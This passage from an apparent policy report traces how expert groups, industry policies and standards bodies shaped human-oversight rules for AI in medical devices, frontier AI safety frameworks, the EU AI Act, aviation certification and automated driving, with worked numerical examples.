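The FDA has had plenty of opportunity to use the scale. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by an official in its surgical devices office, instead shows autonomy as an unnumbered, continuous line from full human control to full autonomy. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy can move a device into the class that needs premarket approval. The FDA can evidently make that judgement case by case without a scale.

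In September 2026 the FDA published a draft guidance on surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that its 50 pages cover topics such as the delay between command and movement, control of the instruments, cybersecurity and training. The draft applies to robots under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose surgeon sits outside the operating room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by Medmarc, which insures device makers.

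The FDA dealt with the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the general public, a much broader group than the one at Halcyon House. According to Medmarc, the topics included terminology, so the agency was still discussing what to call these machines more than nine years after the editorial. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026), so a lack of products does not explain this.

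In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA floated its own scale for software that generates text or images. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the scale would score how independently a function acts, from only providing information to acting without supervision. A separate score would cover potential harm. This fits the IEC committee's view that autonomy and risk are different things, but the discussion paper sets no policy and the FDA may never adopt the proposal.

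The IEC report has come closer to official use, although it was presented as purely informative. Within three years, it helped define a category in a Chinese national standard on classifying robotic medical equipment. Code of China's *YY/T 1686-2020 Medical electrical equipment employing robotic technology* (2020), an English version of the standard, makes a degree of autonomy part of the definition and refers readers to the IEC report for the meaning of that term. China's medical device regulator issues the standards in this series, but the "T" marks this one as voluntary.

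### From workshops to an FDA list

No standards body backed the Halcyon meeting, so somebody would have had to persuade one to take up its scale. By contrast, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body for medical technology, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) ran their own series of workshops on machine learning in medicine. In white papers published in 2019 and 2020, they argued that existing standards did not fully cover systems that learn from data.

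AAMI followed in 2022 with a consensus report, CR34971. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard device makers already use, to machine learning. AAMI uses consensus reports to give early guidance quickly, with less review than a standard receives. In 2023 AAMI and BSI issued a successor, numbered TIR34971 by AAMI and BS/AAMI 34971 by BSI. The FDA put AAMI's guidance on its list of recognised standards and directed manufacturers to it in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices.

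Here a workshop helped bring about a standards document, and the same organisations took part in nearly every step. But the white papers mainly put the subject on the agenda. The 34971 documents take their structure from an existing International Standard, ISO 14971, and follow its steps from analysing risks to monitoring a product after sale. By contrast, ISO took chapters from the car companies' white paper.

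FDA recognition also gives this text less force than it gives most standards. The guidance gives advice but sets no pass mark, so a manufacturer can't prove much by declaring that it followed the guidance. The manufacturer can use the text to show an FDA reviewer that it considered the right hazards.

One of those hazards is overtrust, the part of the chain that concerns human oversight. Suppose software that recommends insulin doses is right 99 times out of 100. A nurse who has accepted several hundred good recommendations may stop checking them and miss a dangerous one. The manufacturer should treat that as a foreseeable risk of the product, as it would a part that wears out. Under ISO 14971, safer design takes priority over warnings, so a hard limit on the dose would be better than a line in the manual telling nurses to stay alert, which would be the weakest response.

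### Good machine learning practice

The link between an expert group and an official text is less direct for "good machine learning practice". Xavier Health, a centre at Xavier University in Ohio, brought companies and regulators together to discuss AI in medicine. In 2018, one of its working groups published a white paper on good practices for systems that continue to learn after release. The FDA used the phrase "good machine learning practices" in a discussion paper in April 2019, and its January 2021 action plan reported that the agency had joined Xavier's AI consortium the year before.

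In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, jointly published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in medical device development. They include keeping training data separate from test data and monitoring systems after release.

The action plan shows that the FDA took part in Xavier's work, but not that regulators adopted Xavier's text. It also lists several other efforts the agency was involved in, including the one by AAMI and BSI, and the principles do not credit any of them. Much of the content was also ordinary good practice in statistics and software engineering. At most, the documents show that Xavier was one of several places where officials and companies worked out similar ideas.

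Xavier's consortium was what the FDA calls a collaborative community, a forum in which public and private members work on shared problems. According to Agler, the FDA does not lead these communities, and they "do not exist to advise the FDA". A committee that formally advises a US agency must generally have a balanced membership and hold open meetings, whereas a private forum can choose its members and hold closed meetings. An official who attends may still learn a great deal.

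The next link is much stronger, as the three regulators' principles largely determined the official text that followed. The regulators had named the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where authorities from many countries coordinate their rules, as a body that could develop the principles further. The forum published its own version in January 2025, after a public consultation. It also has ten principles, most of them recognisably from the earlier text. Neither text is binding unless a national regulator makes it so.

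Both versions contain the same oversight norm, which is to judge how well the person and the software perform together. Suppose that among 100 patients with cancer, the software alone would find 90 and a doctor alone would find 85. When they work together, the doctor wrongly dismisses 12 of the software's 90 correct alarms and finds only three of the ten cancers the software missed. The team finds 81, fewer than either would find alone. A manufacturer that tested only the software would report 90. The norm requires judging the team's result of 81, but it does not specify how large a trial must be or what result is good enough.

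### A plan that officials rejected

The Coalition for Health AI had closer ties to government than the people at Halcyon House did, but later lost those ties. Its founders included Duke, Stanford, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Google. In April 2023 it published a "blueprint" for trustworthy AI in health care.

In December 2023, several of the coalition's leaders published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test AI products independently, and hospitals could consult the results before buying. The co-authors included officials from the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. In October 2024, the coalition released a draft scheme for certifying the laboratories and a standard summary sheet for developers to describe each product.

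By then Republican members of Congress were objecting. They feared that large technology companies and hospitals would gain power over smaller competitors, since the organisations that might run the laboratories also develop or sell AI. Their argument that strict rules can shut out newcomers gained influence after the change of administration in 2025. That October, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, publicly distanced the department from the coalition.

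The critics had identified a real conflict of interest, but they had not shown regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because no rule had yet moved away from the public interest. Their objection still worked, and they did not have to win a vote, as an objector on a standards committee would have. The laboratories needed official backing to become more than a paid testing service, and elected politicians and their appointees could withhold it.

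The coalition's oversight norm was independent testing before a hospital uses a product, followed by monitoring at the hospital, because software trained on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's. The norm survived the dispute over the laboratories. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance that recommends checking AI tools locally and monitoring them in use, and they announced plans for a voluntary certification. Hospitals care about the Joint Commission's opinion because its accreditation helps them qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. They can ignore the certification as long as it stays separate from that accreditation. If the Joint Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, most hospitals would have to follow it, whatever the health department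 thought of the coalition.

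## How company safety policies and expert guidelines entered AI law

A type of policy that AI companies first wrote for themselves became a legal requirement within two years, unlike the six-level scale for surgical robots, which never became a rule. In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a policy on when it would stop building more powerful models. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow such policies.

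Such a policy is usually called a frontier safety framework. In it, a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says what it will do if it finds them.

### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

An early description of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It proposed that developers commit themselves in advance on five points:

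1. Limits: which test results would show that it is unsafe to continue.
2. Protections: which safeguards the developer needs, such as security against theft of the model.
3. Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs.
4. Response: whether it will pause if it cannot improve its safeguards quickly enough.
5. Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR published this on 26 September 2023. Anthropic had adopted its own policy a week earlier, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. METR had been consulting several parties and cited an Anthropic blog post, so METR and Anthropic probably developed the idea together. No wider group had agreed on either text.

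METR wrote that it had designed these policies for developers rather than policymakers, and that they were no substitute for regulation. It reworded that passage a month later, after readers worried that it might suggest the policies could replace regulation. But METR also hoped the policies would be a "testbed" for later rules, and it expected outsiders to demand more than developers had imposed on themselves. Politicians were already interested, and METR's page cites a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Britain's technology secretary.

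OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by May 2024. That month, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had promised to do the same. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

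That promise is firmer than METR's question about whether a developer is prepared to pause. But the companies chose their own thresholds, taking advice from their home governments only "as appropriate", and nobody could enforce the promise. They were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and several missed the deadline.

### What Europe and California did with the idea

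The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from such models. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in a voluntary code published in July 2025, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, and the first of the chapter's ten commitments is to adopt a safety framework.

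All five of METR's points reappear in the chapter, usually in more detail. The Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the full wording. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will reach the next tier and allow a safety margin for errors in testing. They "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its risks are acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework.

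California's route was more political. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then convened an expert working group. A later bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, according to *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis describes the bill as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy organisations, not AI companies.

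In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that their reporting was too inconsistent. The law applies fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework.

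| Text | The limit | What follows if the risk is too high | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | "specific observations about dangerous capabilities" | The developer is "prepared to pause" | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk | In the extreme, the company will "not develop or deploy" | Nobody |
| EU code, 2025 | Measurable "systemic risk tiers" | The company "will only proceed" once the risk is acceptable | The Commission, through the duties in the AI Act |
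| SB 53, 2025 | "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | The developer follows its own published framework | California's attorney general |

The duty to have a framework became stricter, but California dropped the duty to stop. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". It forbids a dangerous release only if the developer's own framework does. The developer sets the limit in all four texts.

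Suppose a framework sets a limit of 50% on a test of how well a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. A new model scores 44%, but users of earlier models found tricks that raised such scores by up to ten points. Under the EU code, the developer has to add a margin for this, which brings the score to 54%, so the model would need better safeguards before release. SB 53 requires no margin, so a developer whose framework has none could release the model. The developer could also raise the limit to 60%, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

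The words "comply with" may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since precise ones are easier to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already found discretionary language and shifting commitments in companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR had proposed a similar exception in 2023, but only for developers that openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe.

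SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It does not define industry-consensus best practices or specify who decides them. An obvious candidate to decide them is the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Only developers of frontier models can join. The forum publishes papers on how to test models, set thresholds and structure a framework.

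A developer that follows few of the forum's recommendations could probably satisfy this clause by explaining why. The recommendations could matter more after an accident, when a lawyer might argue that they define ordinary care.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred New York's RAISE bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed that bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

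In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is still voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways. Signing it does not establish that a company has met its duties, because the code "cannot discharge a duty", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

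METR now bases its own template largely on the law. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on SB 53 and elements common to company policies.

### How the EU wrote its code

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. Those responsible for the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the Oxford study of AI standards. The work took nine months and went through three public drafts.

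Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count more than a thousand participants, but fewer had a real part in the discussion. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl report in *Coded for Privileged Access* that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

The two groups complained mainly about separate workshops where the chairs met model providers. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for their favourites. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said organisers told them at that point that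 only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published, but it had never hidden the workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists them as a source of feedback, along with a survey and the working group meetings. The chairs said they had also used feedback from civil society and independent experts. Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

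The numbers Google complains about matter little if the smaller group gets more time to talk. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, telling the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Gardhouse and colleagues confirm that the Act gives providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one. Much of the providers' privilege therefore came from the legislature.

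Providers also had influence because the code was voluntary, and the drafters would have wasted nine months if none had signed. Twenty-four providers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused.

The best evidence that lobbying worked concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a stronger case of capture than the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, because the text moved toward what the companies wanted and away from the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights.

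It is less certain why the chairs changed the list. They may have had a legal reason, since the Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler programs can discriminate too. The chairs also kept a rule that outside evaluators must normally test a model, although technology companies had resisted external evaluation.

The chairs wrote their text for about five to 15 providers, but they could not control how widely the law would apply it. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the chairs warned that this threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

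### How other industries fill in the open wording

The code often requires "appropriate" or "suitable" measures, and somebody has to decide what those words mean. Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, shows where the definitions can come from.

Its first measure requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the arrangement is adequate. This resembles the "three lines of defence" used in banking, where business managers handle risks, a separate risk department monitors them, and internal auditors check both. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the same structure to AI developers, with the research team as the first line.

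The code has its own small version of the presumption of conformity. A company is presumed to fulfil the measure if, among other things, a board committee or similar independent body oversees risk and an executive such as a chief risk officer monitors it. That executive "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. If a company's head of research also monitors the risks of the models that the research team builds, the company loses the presumption and has to defend the arrangement, even though it has defined the responsibility clearly.

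The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets this commitment by analysing the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the measures. It also notes how the measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries, and uses both the analysis and these practices to set priorities and a detailed checklist for the first measure. The checklist is advice, but a company that follows it will probably have less to explain to the AI Office. Practices that banks and other industries developed for themselves can thus become expected of AI developers.

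Borrowing makes sense where other industries have long experience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a gap of 55 percentage points between current and achievable practice in risk governance, and suggested that AI companies had not adopted existing mature methods. But long use does not prove that a method works. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Other industries also can't supply a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, which is what AI developers lack most.

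### From "human in the loop" to Article 14

The AI Act's rule on human oversight began with a more conventional expert group. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements and described three ways to provide oversight.

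| Term | What the person can do | Example: a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Intervene in every decision | A recruiter approves each rejection |
| Human on the loop | Intervene during design and monitor the system in use | A recruiter watches the rejection rates and steps in if they look wrong |
| Human in command | Oversee the system's overall effects and decide when to use it | The employer decides whether to use the program at all |

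The group's make-up was controversial from the start. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that it had only four ethicists and that industry dominated it. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and others insisted on removing that phrase, and the published text uses "critical concerns" instead. He called the result "ethics washing", but thought the guidelines were the best available basis for further discussion.

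Legislators later restored part of what the group had removed by banning some kinds of social scoring outright in the AI Act. The expert text therefore did not determine the final law on this point.

Official documents confirm the link between the guidelines and the Act's oversight requirement. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI proposed making oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission described the requirements for such systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". The final Act's preamble refers to the guidelines and their seven principles.

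Article 14 does not use the three terms, but it keeps much of the idea behind them. It sets a general duty of effective oversight, under which the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, an option the guidelines had placed under "human in command".

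The law weakened one useful idea from the guidelines, that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs. Article 14 instead requires oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy, which is harder to do as systems become faster and more independent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and halt it safely. An AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself may send a payment before anyone notices a problem, and stopping the agent would not reverse the payment.

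They also found a gap between the duties of companies that make a system and those of companies that use it. The maker must build in oversight measures or tell the user which ones to apply. The user must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the Act does not clearly require it to adopt complex measures. In the hiring example, the software company could recommend that two recruiters check every rejection, and the employer might lawfully assign only one.

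JTC 21 is supposed to fill in the details with a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers oversight, logging and transparency. At the time of Gardhouse and colleagues' study, the standards for high-risk systems were due in the last quarter of 2026. The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties for these systems, including those in Article 14, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

### Aviation, where the regulator helped write the first text

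Under the main software standard for aircraft, engineers trace code back to written requirements. This does not work well for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, so an inspector can read every line of the program and still not know why it classified a road as a runway.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, worked on this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that was developing camera-based systems for pilots. They published two joint reports, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in 2020 and a sequel in 2021. Their answer was "learning assurance", which adds steps for data and training to the usual development process:

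1. Specify the conditions in which the system must work.
2. Check that the data cover those conditions.
3. Train the network and test it on data that it has not seen.
4. Check that it still behaves correctly on the aircraft's own hardware.

Suppose a landing system reads 99% of 10,000 test images correctly but misreads 40 of the 100 that show a wet runway at dusk. Those 40 errors are only 0.4% of all the images, so they barely lower the average, but a pilot landing in those conditions would have a system that fails two times in five. A developer that specified those conditions at the start would know to test them separately.

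EASA made learning assurance a central part of its guidance, first issued in 2021 and extended in 2024. The idea moved quickly from first text to official guidance because the regulator had co-written that text. Co-writing it also gave one company an early say in rules it would have to meet, although the company was a start-up rather than an established firm.

The French DEEL white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, is closer to an ordinary consensus document. A working group at a research institute in Toulouse, with members from industry and universities, published it in March 2021. It sets no requirements and mostly lists difficulties, such as how to specify what a network should do, show that the data are representative and explain the network's output.

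EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, and SAE were already working on a formal standard through a joint AI group they had set up in 2019, with regulators among the participants. Airbus and Thales engineers worked on the white paper and in the joint group, so ideas could easily pass between the two. But the group started first and published its own list of concerns in 2021, so the white paper was at most one influence among several.

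The group's main product is a process standard, numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. It was behind schedule and still a draft at the end of 2025, even though its first edition was to cover only systems that stop learning before they enter service. Regulators were involved early, but that evidently did not make the formal stage quick.

In November 2025, before the industry standard was finished, EASA proposed its own specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The AI Act leaves most aviation rules to the sector's own legislation, but future rules under that legislation must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. If EASA accepts the finished standard as a way to meet its specifications, manufacturers that follow it will have less to prove.

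## Whether the agreed norms hold up when tested

Most of the expert texts described so far contain few numbers, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Two exceptions, both from automated driving, are a formula for how far a car should stay behind the one in front and a mathematical model of a careful human driver. Researchers have tested both. The formula is correct, but how much safety it provides depends on numbers that the related standard leaves open. One of the UN's two versions of the driver model crashed in situations where real drivers had not.

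### Mobileye's safe-distance formula

The formula comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a rule that engineers could prove. They estimated that test driving would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate the very low accident rate they had in mind, and would have to start again after every software change.

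They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind." A car obeys that rule if it keeps at least this distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
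| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Weakest braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car may still be accelerating before it starts to brake, which would carry it 10.25 metres and raise its speed to 21 m/s. It would then need 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be 40.4 metres.

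The proof covers the rear car's dangerous moments one at a time. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap falls below d, it must accelerate no harder than a during the response time and then brake at b or harder, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that it cannot hit the front car in the meantime. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof for cars that follow one another.

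The result still depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. The last column below shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if each car were five metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Weakest rear braking (b) | Hardest front braking (B) | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
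| 4 m/s² | No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Suppose a developer assumes that cars ahead never brake harder than 6 m/s², so its car follows at 32 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does no more than the rule requires, they collide at about 29 km/h. Assuming no limit on the front car's braking would prevent this, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally that way.

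Choosing these values therefore means deciding how much risk to accept for how much traffic, and nobody can derive the answer from the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who were company engineers, argued that regulation should set the values. On this point, they agreed with the critics who want public bodies to make such choices.

### Who sets the values

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, had a working group on the subject by 2020. One example in the group's slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), is how hard an automated car should assume the car ahead can brake, which is B in Mobileye's formula. Jack Weast of Intel chaired the group for more than two years. When he stepped down, people from Waymo and Uber served as acting chair and secretary (IEEE, 2022).

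The group published its standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in each of several driving situations, but it does not set values for those assumptions. It also excludes errors in what the car's sensors perceive or its software predicts, and the group warns on its IEEE web page that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". Mobileye's paper seems to have influenced the problem the standard addresses more than its solution, since the group wanted a text that would work with other companies' safety models too.

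The later IEEE 3321 offers "approaches to identify values" for the assumptions and to check them. It is a recommended practice, so developers still choose the values. Two companies' cars could keep quite different distances from the car ahead and both comply with IEEE 2846, as long as each company had considered how hard that car might brake. A 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user.

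A regulator can set the distance directly. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at Level 3 on motorways. Its original text, which Lexploria reproduces, requires a gap of at least 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the other values from the example, Mobileye's formula gives 30.2 metres at that speed if b is 4 m/s² and 17.2 metres if b is 6 m/s². An inspector can check whether a car keeps the UN distance without knowing what braking rates the developer assumed.

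### The UN's "competent and careful" driver

Regulation 157 also contains a more ambitious test for situations that its specific rules do not cover. In these, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. To make this measurable, an annex describes two simulated drivers. A crash that a simulated driver avoids counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too.

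One of the situations is a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane suddenly moves in front. The first simulated driver, which the regulation calls "Performance model 1", responds as follows:

1. It notices the other car once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.
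4. It reaches its full braking of 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s², after another 0.6 seconds.

These numbers came from Japan, whose experts proposed the model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation gives neither sources nor reasons for the numbers. They refer to a document by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association for some of the background.

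The revision history in JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) dates the first version to October 2020, four months after the UN forum approved the regulation. The framework's stated aims include supporting the development of international standards and regulations. JAMA's members build cars that are judged partly against the simulated driver, and a slow simulated driver makes the test easier to pass. They therefore have a motive to favor a slow one, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than a motive.

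Olleja and colleagues tested the simulated drivers against real ones, using an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars for up to three years. Starting from 685 dangerous cut-ins, they and an earlier team narrowed the sample to 38 near-crashes that they could reconstruct from video. For each one, they replaced the real driver's braking with a constant speed and let the simulated driver decide when to brake. If nobody braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

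| Compared with the real driver | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later and avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 38 |

When the first model braked, it typically did so half a second later than the person had. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 metres in that time. All three crashes involved cars that moved sideways unusually fast, which matters because the model always takes 1.15 seconds to react. Suppose the other car is 1.8 metres wide and its lane is 3.5 metres wide. If it drifts over at 0.5 m/s, it is only 10 centimetres across the line when the model is ready to brake. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.25 metres across. A real driver would probably react faster to the swerve.

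The second model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the person did. In five events it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A test based on this model could be too strict. It might count a crash as preventable because the simulated driver had already slowed for a harmless wobble that a careful person would have ignored.

The sample favours the real drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a crash the driver avoided. The researchers also left out people who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. The study therefore cannot show how often the models would do better than a driver who failed to avoid a crash. The results still count against the first model, because nobody had selected the volunteers for their skill, and a "competent and careful" driver should be able to avoid crashes that ordinary attentive drivers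 avoided.

The regulation describes the two models as guidance and does not specify which one to prefer. A manufacturer and an inspector could therefore disagree about whether a crash was preventable and both find support in the same annex.

### Rules that rely on a person stepping in

The simulated drivers are already watching the road, but a real driver at Level 3 may be watching a film when the car signals for them to take over. Under Regulation 157, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after that signal before it begins to slow to a stop.

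Ten seconds is enough for most people to take over driving in most experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Where the average was long, the differences between drivers also tended to be large, so a limit based on averages would be too short for the slowest drivers in the conditions that slow everyone down.

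Drivers were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. In many studies, each volunteer takes over several times within an hour, while an owner of a reliable car might go months without a request. The averages could therefore understate how long drivers take on real roads.

People take much longer to resume control when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some took more than ten seconds, by which time a car that followed UN Regulation 157 could have started to slow down. This makes the rule sounder than one that relies on the driver alone, although stopping in a motorway lane can also be dangerous.

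Making people watch the road may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself reliably around a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an object in its path, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it, and instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The drivers were supervising the car, as at Level 2, so the result does not apply directly to Level 3. But it is a serious problem for any rule that measures supervision by whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands on the wheel.

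Outside cars, the evidence is more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the person and system together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a person tended to help when the person was more accurate than the system and to hurt when the system was more accurate.

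This comparison is a little unfair to oversight, whose purpose may be to catch a few disastrous errors even if average accuracy falls. A better test is what people do when the system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

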